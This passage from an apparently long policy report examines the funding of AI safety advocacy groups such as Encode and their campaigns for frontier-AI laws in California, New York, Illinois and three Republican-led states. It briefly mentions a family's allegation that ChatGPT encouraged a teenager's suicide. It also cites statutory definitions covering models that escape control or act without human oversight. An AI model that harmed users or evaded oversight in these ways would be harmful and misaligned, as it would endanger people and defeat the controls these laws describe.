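Tallinn has also given money alongside AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, names him in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* as a philanthropic supporter of a research fund whose other backers included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Encode and Midas look at who is giving them money, so a donor's joint projects with AI companies don't count against a gift.

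Secure AI Project doesn't publicly disclose its donors, according to the Washington Examiner. The Fund's announcement lists $520,000 from Tallinn, but any donors who don't publish their grants remain unknown, and outsiders can't tell what share of the group's budget Tallinn covers.

### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) that lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that it would have to shut down unless it raised more money within 30 days. The usual donors had turned it down. It closed later that year.

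The Center had grown from four volunteers in June 2023 to ten staff in January 2025. Its $288,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund was less than $30,000 per employee, so it couldn't have survived on that grant alone. Green-Lowe warned that closing would also damage relationships with congressional offices and make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing.

He opened a longer argument with the appeal, saying that people worried about AI should spend more on advocacy and less on research. He argued that research helps only if lawmakers hear about it, and that many of the congressional staff he met had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. In his view, they also needed to be told exactly what to do and who would support it. The Center therefore wrote a model bill that would make private audits mandatory and let a small government office block a new AI system if an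 audit was unsatisfactory. To appeal to Republicans, it later revised the bill to rely more on private auditors and less on government administration.

Green-Lowe's best example is the Nucleic Acid Screening Act of 2024. The bill would have provided $5 million to develop ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are, making it harder for a terrorist to order the ingredients of a bioweapon. He considered it fairly uncontroversial, yet the Center was the only organisation listed as endorsing it. He thought the lack of other endorsements signalled to Congress that experts didn't consider the risk important. He also thought the Center's contacts would be valuable if a serious AI accident made Congress want to act quickly, because congressional staff would call the people they already knew.

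The argument is persuasive about what legislators need, but less so about whether donors should have saved this group. The Center counted 406 congressional meetings, 20 events and 46 media appearances, all of which measure activity. Three offices accepted its edits to their bills, but none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress. A donor could accept all this and still think another group would use the money better.

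Some donors did pay for advocacy. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about nine times as much for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as for the Center for AI Policy. In 2025 Encode, Secure AI Project, the Action Fund and the AI Policy Institute, which commissions polls on AI, accounted for about $3.3 million of the $34.3 million the fund recommended, or slightly less than a tenth. This underestimates the money for advocacy because other recipients also do some, but it fits Green-Lowe's claim that advocacy gets the smaller share. None of the four is on the fund's 2026 list so far.

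Donors may also have disagreed with the Center's focus on Congress. Green-Lowe chose Congress because it can overrule the states and rarely repeals its own laws. Encode focused on the states, and three of them have since passed laws on frontier AI while Congress has passed none. That record favours Encode's approach, although Green-Lowe could still prove right if Congress preempts the state laws.

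Revanur agrees with him about the shortage, and told Qureshi that AI advocacy is among the "most under-resourced and talent-constrained" ways to help. Both run or ran groups that would benefit if donors agreed. The Center's closure is stronger evidence of a shortage, since the group had ten staff and regular access to congressional offices, yet went from expanding to closing within months.

### Ties to Democratic donors

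The Washington Examiner argued in April 2026 that Encode and Secure AI Project, which were promoting AI bills in three Republican-led states, had financial and staffing ties to the left. For Encode, it pointed to the Omidyar money and said recent tax filings showed that liberal grantmakers still supported the group. It also reported that several staff members had worked for Democratic legislators or left-leaning groups, and that Revanur had interned for Cori Bush, a former Democratic congresswoman. Encode had deleted an old blog post criticising Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations.

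The article's case against Secure AI Project rests more on where the group's staff used to work. Nick Beckstead, who leads the group, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving. The group's policy director worked there too, and Moskovitz is a major Democratic donor. Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving may fund Secure AI Project, but the article doesn't establish that, since a former employer isn't necessarily a current funder.

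Both groups replied that they work with both parties. Billen called Encode a nonpartisan nonprofit that works with policymakers at every level of government. A spokesman for Secure AI Project said the group was proud to support Republican and Democratic legislators, and that much of the interest came from elected officials who had approached it because the public wanted guardrails on AI. Encode's January 2026 campaign donation in Utah went to a Republican, Doug Fiefia.

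Encode's early reliance on a liberal donor is well supported, because Revanur disclosed it herself. The claim about recent money is harder to assess, because the article names no grants or amounts. It also leaves out Tallinn, whose $516,000 is the largest known grant to Encode and whose giving doesn't follow party lines. Since 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended about $2.3 million for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, which is more than it has recommended for Encode, LASST and Midas combined, even counting all the matching money. In 2026 the fund also recommended $295,000 for the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

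A conservative critic could see those grants as confirming the problem. The Examiner quotes Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, who wrote in 2021 that there is nothing inherently wrong with a conservative group taking liberal money, but that scepticism is warranted when its positions shift as the money arrives. The article doesn't show such a shift by any of the Republican legislators or groups involved.

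### A small network of donors

Critics also object that much of the money comes from people connected to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to do good and has long treated AI as a major risk. Green-Lowe recalled that news coverage used to present AI safety advocacy as a naive or corrupt pet project of billionaires with vested interests. He thought reporters had since moved on to the policies themselves, and he credited the Center's work with journalists for the change.

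The grant lists support part of the criticism. Tallinn funded every grant in the table before 2026, and he and Moskovitz funded all of those in 2026. The 2024 panel included Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that came out of effective altruism. Some recommenders also lead groups that the Fund supports. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, both on the 2025 panel, run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was recommended for $1.6 million in that round. This overlap shows how small the field is, but it isn't evidence that they steered money to their own institute, because nearly all of the $1.6 million came from the Freedom Track, on which neither of them sat.

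New funds don't always bring new donors. Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026, uses the same evaluation method as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and plans four rounds a year. Its first money came from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund (another funder with roots in effective altruism) and others, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund also shares its recommenders' advice with outside donors, in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). This could bring in more money while the same twelve people still judge who deserves it.

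The Fund answers that its panels change regularly and that recommenders are free to support work outside Tallinn's priorities. The Fairness Track has brought in people from other parts of the AI debate, such as Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Encode's older supporters, such as Archewell and America's Promise Alliance, have no obvious connection to effective altruism. The sums are also small compared with the industry's. The Fund's recommendations for Encode, LASST and Midas since 2024 total about $2 million, while Leading the Future has raised $125 million.

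None of this shows that the donors control the groups' work. The Fund's grants to the three groups are for general support and aren't tied to a particular bill or lawsuit. But a donor who picks groups that already agree with him doesn't need to direct them. The more realistic danger is that a group will hesitate to offend the one or two donors who could close it by not renewing a grant. LASST looks more exposed to this than Encode, which has more supporters.

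### The Musk connection

OpenAI has suggested that Elon Musk, who was suing it, might be behind some of its critics, and it demanded donor records from several of them. The most concrete link between Musk and Encode is the Future of Life Institute, which received $10 million from Musk in 2015 and which Encode lists as a supporter.

This link is weak because the 2015 gift paid for research grants and Encode didn't exist until 2020. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave the institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars at the time, which made Musk's contribution a small part of its money. Some of Musk's money may have reached Encode through the institute, but there is no public record of it, and Encode hasn't published the size or date of the institute's support.

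Calvin and Johnston both deny that Musk funds their groups. A gift from him today would also break their rules, since he runs xAI, a frontier developer. The stronger connection is to Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Two of the seven institutions that Encode names as supporters therefore have close ties to him.

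## Sponsoring and passing state AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

Encode campaigned for the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The California campaign, which took two bills, is the best documented. The official papers on those bills show fairly clearly what the sponsors gained and lost.

### What an outside sponsor does

Only a legislator can introduce a bill in California, so a nonprofit must first find one willing to author its bill. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that carried an anonymous account by SB 1047's supporters, describes an informal start in which someone asked an acquaintance of the blogger to explain AI risk to a state senator. She planned her pitch in the car on the way to his office, and a few months later she heard that he was thinking hard about how to help. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, later authored both SB 1047 and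 SB 53.

Sponsors then work on the text with the author's staff. Nathan Calvin, now at Encode, helped shape SB 1047 while he worked for one of its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. He also defended it, answering common objections on the 80,000 Hours podcast and discussing it with Dean Ball, a prominent critic, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*.

Revanur said in her 80,000 Hours interview that Encode prefers to find a practice that a couple of AI companies already follow voluntarily and try to make it compulsory for all of them. This weakens the opposition, because a company can't easily call its own practice unworkable.

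Sponsors then gather supporters. Legislative staff list a bill's supporters and opponents in the analysis they write before each hearing or floor vote. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), names the three sponsors as the bill's "source" and lists about 45 other supporters, including the state federation of labour unions, the University of California and The Midas Project. It lists eight opponents, all business or trade groups. According to Revanur, Encode brought in unions and Hollywood actors to support SB 1047.

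A bill has to get through committees and a floor vote in each house. At hearings, the bill's author usually brings supporting witnesses, often from the sponsors. Sponsors also write letters that staff can quote. In its letter on SB 53, Secure AI Project matched each main provision to recommendations in a report that Governor Newsom had commissioned. Staff in both houses quoted the letter at length in their official analyses, where legislators could read the sponsor's case.

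Opponents ask for amendments. Revanur says California's sponsors are "in the room" for many of the talks over these amendments, which is unusual elsewhere. Sponsors can tell the bill's author which concessions would seriously damage the bill and which wouldn't matter much. But the author decides, and Revanur credits Wiener with making the hard trade-offs. A sponsor that dislikes the result can withdraw its support, though it may then end up with no law.

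After a bill passes the legislature, advocates lobby the governor to sign it. SB 1047 reached Newsom on 9 September 2024, and he had until the end of the month to act. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, urged him to sign it in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Encode also keeps working after bills become law. Revanur says it is trying to make sure the state offices enforcing these laws have enough money and expert staff.

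### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 was much more demanding than the laws that followed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer's main duties would have been to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and misuse, and have a way to shut it down completely.

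Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. Outside audits would have started in 2028. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, and the operators of large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

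The ban on unreasonably risky releases is the biggest difference from the later laws. It would have let California challenge a company's judgement that a model was safe enough, whereas SB 53 mainly holds companies to their own policies.

The penalties were also larger. California's attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

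The California Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade groups TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, and people at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Midha and Harris (2024), in *California’s Senate Bill 1047*, presented the bill as the tip of an iceberg, with more than 600 AI bills under consideration across the United States. The Assembly committee thought that much of the criticism rested on misconceptions. It pointed out that the bill didn't create a licensing system and wouldn't affect startups spending less than $100 million on a model. The shutdown rule covered only models under the developer's control, so open-source models that people downloaded wouldn't contain a kill switch.

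Wiener still made concessions. He replaced a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, with a smaller board. By the final vote, the bill covered companies that modified an existing model only if they spent at least $10 million doing so, according to Andrews in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024, after the Senate had approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1.

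Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*, 2024). In his veto message, he agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he argued that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not it was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

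Newsom's first reason is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53 a year later, since that law also covers only the largest models and puts most of its duties on companies with high revenues. It probably mattered more that SB 53 required much less of companies and that Newsom had by then received expert advice he had asked for.

### SB 53 grows, then shrinks

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier AI, led by Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes. While they worked, Wiener introduced a much narrower bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that the April version covered only protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security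 California Action were already sponsoring it. The committee received no opposition in time for its hearing, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May.

The working group's June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and outside assessment of AI risks. In July, Wiener expanded SB 53 to include safety policies, reports on new models and incident reporting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out further changes he accepted at a hearing on 16 July. These included annual outside audits from 2030, fines of up to $10 million for the worst repeat violations, and an exemption for developers with less than $100 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had recently suggested the same revenue figure.

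Revanur told her interviewer that audits had been "very central" to the bill originally. SB 1047 included them, but SB 53 didn't until this hearing. The committee added them because the working group favoured outside assessment, and the committee also cited audits in a New York bill. Encode had backed audits the year before, so it may have kept the idea under discussion, but it wasn't the idea's only source.

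The audit requirement stayed in the bill for about seven weeks. In early September, Wiener narrowed the bill in 13 ways "to address opposition concerns", according to a second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September. The table shows some of the most important changes.

| Provision | After the July hearing | As signed |
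|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Company publishes them | Company sends confidential summaries to the state |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | Company must report it | Company must report it if it results in death or injury |
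| Changes to which companies the law covers | Attorney general can make them | Legislature must make them |

A change of a few words narrowed the rule on reporting theft. The July version would have required a company to report that hackers had copied its most dangerous model even if nobody had yet come to harm, but the final law doesn't require a report for the theft alone.

The sponsors' most specific claim of success concerns models that companies use internally before releasing them to the public. Revanur says industry wanted to remove these models from the bill and the sponsors fought hard to keep them in. The legislative papers partly support her. The final law still covers internal use, but the public no longer gets to see the assessments. The papers don't show who saved the provision, so the sponsors' credit for it depends on her account. She also described the new reporting channel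 as a way for employees to raise the alarm, but under the statute the company itself sends the summaries, and employees have separate protections for reporting to the attorney general.

### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

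Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card.

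All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the relevant authority within 24 hours. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

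The law's penalty clause lets only the attorney general seek civil penalties, and only against large frontier developers. A smaller company that failed to report an incident would be breaking the law, but the state couldn't fine it under this clause.

The Senate approved the amended bill 29–8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The vote in May had been 37–0, and the drop in support suggests that the early consensus was more for protecting whistleblowers than for regulating frontier developers. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and other critics while the bill was pending. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

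### New York settles for something close to California's law

New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, while SB 53 was still mostly about whistleblowers. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes carried it. (In New York and Illinois, "sponsor" normally means the legislator who carries a bill, and outside groups have no equivalent formal role.)

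The California committee's July analysis describes the RAISE Act as requiring a safety plan, independent audits, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 72 hours. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The analysis links to an amended draft, so legislators may have removed some of these provisions before the final vote.

Governor Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments followed in March 2026. They aligned New York's definitions and most of its duties with California's, including the $500 million revenue threshold, and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the amended act neither requires audits nor protects whistleblowers.

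New York kept the 72-hour deadline and created an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The attorney general can sue for penalties. The technology industry had opposed a separate New York standard, and the amendments addressed much of that objection. The super PAC Leading the Future later campaigned against Bores.

Revanur counts the RAISE Act among Encode's successes and says California's example made the work in New York easier. But she doesn't identify any provision Encode won in New York, so the public evidence of its influence there is much weaker than in California, where official papers name Encode as a sponsor and reproduce the coalition's arguments.

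### Illinois brings back audits

Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May 2026, according to AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Requires Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Labs* (2026). Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

The law follows the California and New York model by requiring published frameworks and incident reports. It also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing their reports.

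The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* gives the Illinois law's revenue threshold as $500 million, the same as in California and New York. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Particle News. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins (2026) put the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

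OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Trade groups still criticised it, warning about legal liability, the lack of settled auditing standards and the effect on open-source models. The concessions the bill's authors made in bargaining are less clear than in California, but the bill kept its audit rule, which starts two years earlier than the one Wiener dropped would have.

OpenAI had opposed audits during the fight over SB 53, so this was a big change in its position. Revanur thought that OpenAI's researchers had pressured its policy staff, that outside criticism was having some effect, and that the company had realised its hostile approach wasn't working. She did not attribute the change to Encode alone. Support from two of the companies that the law would bind probably made it much easier for legislators to vote yes.

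### The three laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
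| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### The objection to conflicting state rules

Companies and their lawyers often complain that each state adds its own version of the rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an emerging patchwork. Even Anthropic, in its letter supporting SB 53, said it would prefer one federal standard.

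So far, the states have mostly copied each other. Newsom's signing message presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York rewrote its law to match. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) found the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except for Illinois's audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) went further and called them "essentially a national framework". Illinois lawmakers wanted that result. Dougherty (2026) reported their estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market.

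The three states' main duties don't contradict each other, and a company can largely satisfy them by following the strictest rule on each point. It could report every incident within 72 hours and use one auditor's findings to check its compliance in all three states. The main burden is sending similar information to different agencies and dealing with three attorneys general, who may disagree about what the company's framework promised.

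The differences between state laws could grow, because California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and other states needn't adopt them. SB 53 has two small safeguards against duplication. It overrides local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict. Industry would prefer Congress to override the state laws altogether.

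### Objections about cost and design

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association raised other objections in a joint letter, which the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes. They thought a $1 million fine was excessive for a possible paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to fix mistakes. They also warned that 15 days might not be long enough to establish the facts of an incident.

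The law gives companies some leeway by basing penalties on how serious a violation is and letting companies amend incident reports as they learn more. A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could receive one, although fines for multiple violations could add up.

On running costs, the sponsors argued that SB 53 required little beyond what large companies were already doing, and Anthropic agreed in its letter. That argument is weaker for Illinois's audits, which add a new annual expense. The state governments also pay. California expected its emergency services office to need perhaps a few million dollars a year to handle reports.

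The trade groups also feared that hackers or foreign governments might obtain the confidential reports. SB 53 exempts those reports from public-records requests and limits summaries about internal models to staff who need to see them. Whether that is enough depends on the state's security, and Revanur herself says states often have weaker information security than the federal government.

Their best objection was that a revenue threshold could miss a small company with a dangerous model. They cited DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. The governor's working group had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size. Wiener answered that the bill shouldn't burden startups, and the legislature acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies may need regulation later. The compromise is politically reasonable, but it leaves a gap in a law about catastrophic risk, because a model's danger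 doesn't depend on its developer's sales.

### How much credit the nonprofits deserve

Wiener might have passed something like SB 53 without Encode and its allies. He carried both California bills, tried again after a veto and made the final decisions in the negotiations. He could also have worked with other organisations, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored SB 1047 but not SB 53.

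The expert report probably shaped SB 53's content more than the sponsors did. The same three groups already backed the bill in April, when it had no provisions on safety frameworks or incident reports. Those were added in July, a few weeks after the report came out. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report "perhaps gave the green light" for the expansion. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) credits the report and quotes its three leaders but doesn't mention the sponsors.

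Revanur concedes much of this. She said SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory" and that alarm about newer AI models had already changed the mood in Sacramento. But she argues that SB 1047 made the report possible, because Newsom set up the working group after vetoing the bill. That means the report isn't a fully separate cause, though Newsom had already ordered state agencies to study AI risks in 2023 and might have sought expert advice anyway.

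Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 came in September, too late to explain most of the bill's progress. By then the bill had passed the Senate and several committees, and Wiener had made his largest concessions. The letter may have mattered more to Newsom, who could now sign a bill that a leading California AI company called workable. It also made it harder for trade groups to claim to speak for the whole industry.

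Public opinion was favourable but can't explain why one bill failed and the other passed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a poll by one of the bill's sponsors found that 77% of Californians supported requiring safety tests for AI models. The poll deserves some caution because it came from a sponsor.

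The nonprofits' strongest claim to influence rests on their early work on SB 1047. They helped write the bill, built a coalition around it and got it through the legislature before the governor was ready to sign a frontier AI bill. SB 53 reused some of that work, including the 10^26 threshold, the safety plans and CalCompute. California would probably have passed some transparency law within a few years anyway, but without the earlier campaign the law might well have come later and not covered companies' internal use of their models.

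Encode's influence in New York and Illinois is harder to determine, because legislators there could copy an existing law and those in Illinois also had the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. Draft amendments from Encode, or an account from a legislator's staff of what Encode persuaded them to change, would be much better evidence than its campaigning for bills that passed.

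## Campaigns in Republican-led states

In 2026, Encode and Secure AI Project promoted the Californian model in three Republican-controlled states: Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee. Republican legislators in each state introduced bills on AI safety plans at the start of the year. The White House opposed all three bills, and they had failed by the end of April.

### Hiring lobbyists and finding a legislator

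The groups began by registering lobbyists. Andrew Doris, a policy analyst at Secure AI Project, registered in Utah in October 2025, about three months before the bill appeared there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. Secure AI Project also hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House.

In Nebraska, Encode and Secure AI Project hired the same firm, Radcliffe, Gilbertson & Brady, within days of each other in early January. According to the Washington Examiner's reading of state records, they spent nearly $50,000 combined on lobbying there between January and mid-March, not counting staff time. Encode alone reported spending about the same amount on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025. The two groups also appear to have shared a firm in Tennessee. The newspaper gives no totals for Utah or Tennessee,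 so the cost of the whole effort is unknown.

The legislators were Senator Tanya Storer in Nebraska, Senator Ken Yager in Tennessee and Representative Doug Fiefia in Utah. Fiefia was an obvious person to ask because he had worked at Google and, in his first year in office, had passed a law requiring social media companies to let users take their data to rival services.

On 14 January, Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's state Senate campaign, days before he introduced his bill, HB 286. The Examiner identifies the donor only as "Encode AI". This is probably Encode AI Corporation, which also does the group's federal lobbying, since a charity couldn't legally make the gift. Utah candidates generally have to report a contribution within 31 days, according to the state's disclosure website, so Fiefia's report should give the donor's full legal name.

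### What the bills required

All three bills borrowed heavily from California's SB 53. They kept its $500 million revenue threshold and its main duties, which were to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the state.

The main addition was child protection. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would also have required a large frontier developer with a popular chatbot to publish a plan for preventing the chatbot from harming minors. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) would have extended this duty to other companies with at least $25 million in revenue, if their chatbots had a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors. It would therefore have covered much smaller businesses than SB 53 does.

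The Utah and Nebraska bills also restored some of the provisions Senator Wiener had given up in California. Companies would have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt. Nebraska's attorney general could have updated the law's definitions of covered companies without new legislation. But neither bill required the annual audits that Illinois later adopted, and companies would only have had to describe how they used outside assessors.

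| | Utah HB 286 | Nebraska LB 1083 | Tennessee SB 2171 / HB 1898 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried by | Doug Fiefia | Tanya Storer | Ken Yager, in the Senate |
| Maximum penalty for a frontier developer | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation | Civil penalties |
| White House involvement | Memo and private talks | Private talks | Private talks, then an amendment |
| Furthest point reached | Approval by a House committee | Committee approval, with the text replaced | Passage by the House, 94–0 |
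| Died | 6 March | 17 April | 23 April, when the session ended |

The bills left technical decisions to the companies because, Doris told a hearing in February, most legislators lack the expertise to write detailed AI rules. He said the state should let developers set their own standards and "hold them to their own promises" (summarised in the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*). Under this approach, which SB 53 also takes, a company could comply by promising little.

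### Who had the idea?

The Examiner relies largely on timing to suggest that Encode and Secure AI Project drove these bills. In each state, the groups registered lobbyists before a Republican introduced the legislation. For Utah, the Examiner also cites the donation.

The timing shows that the groups had planned their lobbying and probably knew the bills were coming, but not who approached whom. Even if a legislator had the idea and asked Encode for help, Encode would have wanted its lobbyists registered before the bill appeared. The donation is even weaker evidence of the bill's origin, since a bill this detailed was very likely in draft by 14 January. The money could have rewarded Fiefia for a decision he had already made, or encouraged him to keep going under pressure. Critics could fairly object to either, but neither would mean that Encode had bought the idea.

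There is better evidence that the groups helped write the legislation. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, a press release, credits "extensive input from AI experts and child safety groups" and quotes both Doris and Encode's Adam Billen. Billen later told the Washington Examiner that Encode had worked with people from both parties in Utah, including legislators and "survivor parents", to "help craft smart policy".

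The texts support the same conclusion, because Utah's and Nebraska's bills define a child safety incident in almost identical words that don't come from SB 53. Somebody was circulating a draft, and the two groups are the most obvious candidates. The wording could also have spread through Future Caucus, a network of younger lawmakers. Fiefia co-chairs its task force on state AI policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

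The legislators also had their own reasons. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that Fiefia was inspired by Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Secure AI Project told the Washington Examiner that public support for guardrails "likely underpins much of the inbound interest we have from elected officials". That implies at least some legislators approached the group first, though it didn't say which. Fiefia didn't respond to the newspaper's questions.

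Most likely, the groups supplied much of the text and the legislators were willing partners. Which side contacted the other first is still unknown. Emails between the groups and the legislators' offices, and the dates when the legislators first asked for a draft, would help to settle this.

The Examiner also objects to who funds this work. Its first article on Utah cites 2024 tax filings that show grants to Encode of $125,000 from Hopelab, part of Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation. The grants confirm that liberal donors were still supporting Encode, but not that their money paid for the Utah campaign.

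### Polls and text messages

Encode commissioned a poll in Utah with help from Secure AI Project. According to the press release for HB 286, 90% of Utah voters favoured making AI developers adopt safety protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children", 76% of them strongly, and 71% were more worried that Utah would regulate AI too little than too much. The release doesn't give the sample size. Scott Wisor, Secure AI Project's policy director, said support was 91% among both Republicans and Democrats.

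Anchor Research polled 503 likely Tennessee voters on the same requirement in February 2026 and found 88% in favour, according to the Upper Cumberland Business Journal's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths*. The random error on that figure is about three percentage points.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem. It combines catastrophic risks with protecting children, and few people will say no to protecting children. As reported, the question doesn't mention costs or the argument that Washington should set the rules. AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac poll of Americans on government regulation of AI more generally. About nine in ten Democrats wanted more government involvement, but only six in ten Republicans did. That is still a majority, and the two polls had different questions and respondents.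 But Republican support for a particular bill is probably well below 91% once voters have heard the case against it.

Encode then used its poll to campaign for the bill. It paid for mass text messages telling Utah voters that "an unelected White House bureaucrat" was trying to override what they wanted, and urging them to press their representatives to support the bill. In Tennessee, the two groups campaigned as Tennesseans for AI Safety and also publicised a commissioned poll under that name. The name made the campaign look more local than it was, since the organisations are based in Washington and San Francisco, and voters who saw it might not have known who was behind it. Local advocacy names are common in American politics.

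### Child safety and states' rights

Storer and Yager both presented their bills largely as ways to protect children. This focus attracted supporters who might never have joined a campaign about rogue AI. Nobody testified against the Nebraska bill, and the witnesses for it included Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Family Alliance, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and the state attorney general's office, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026).

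The emphasis on child safety also had a legal reason. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened states that regulated AI but made an exception for child safety. Storer told the committee that her bill therefore complied with the order, and Doris made a similar argument in Tennessee.

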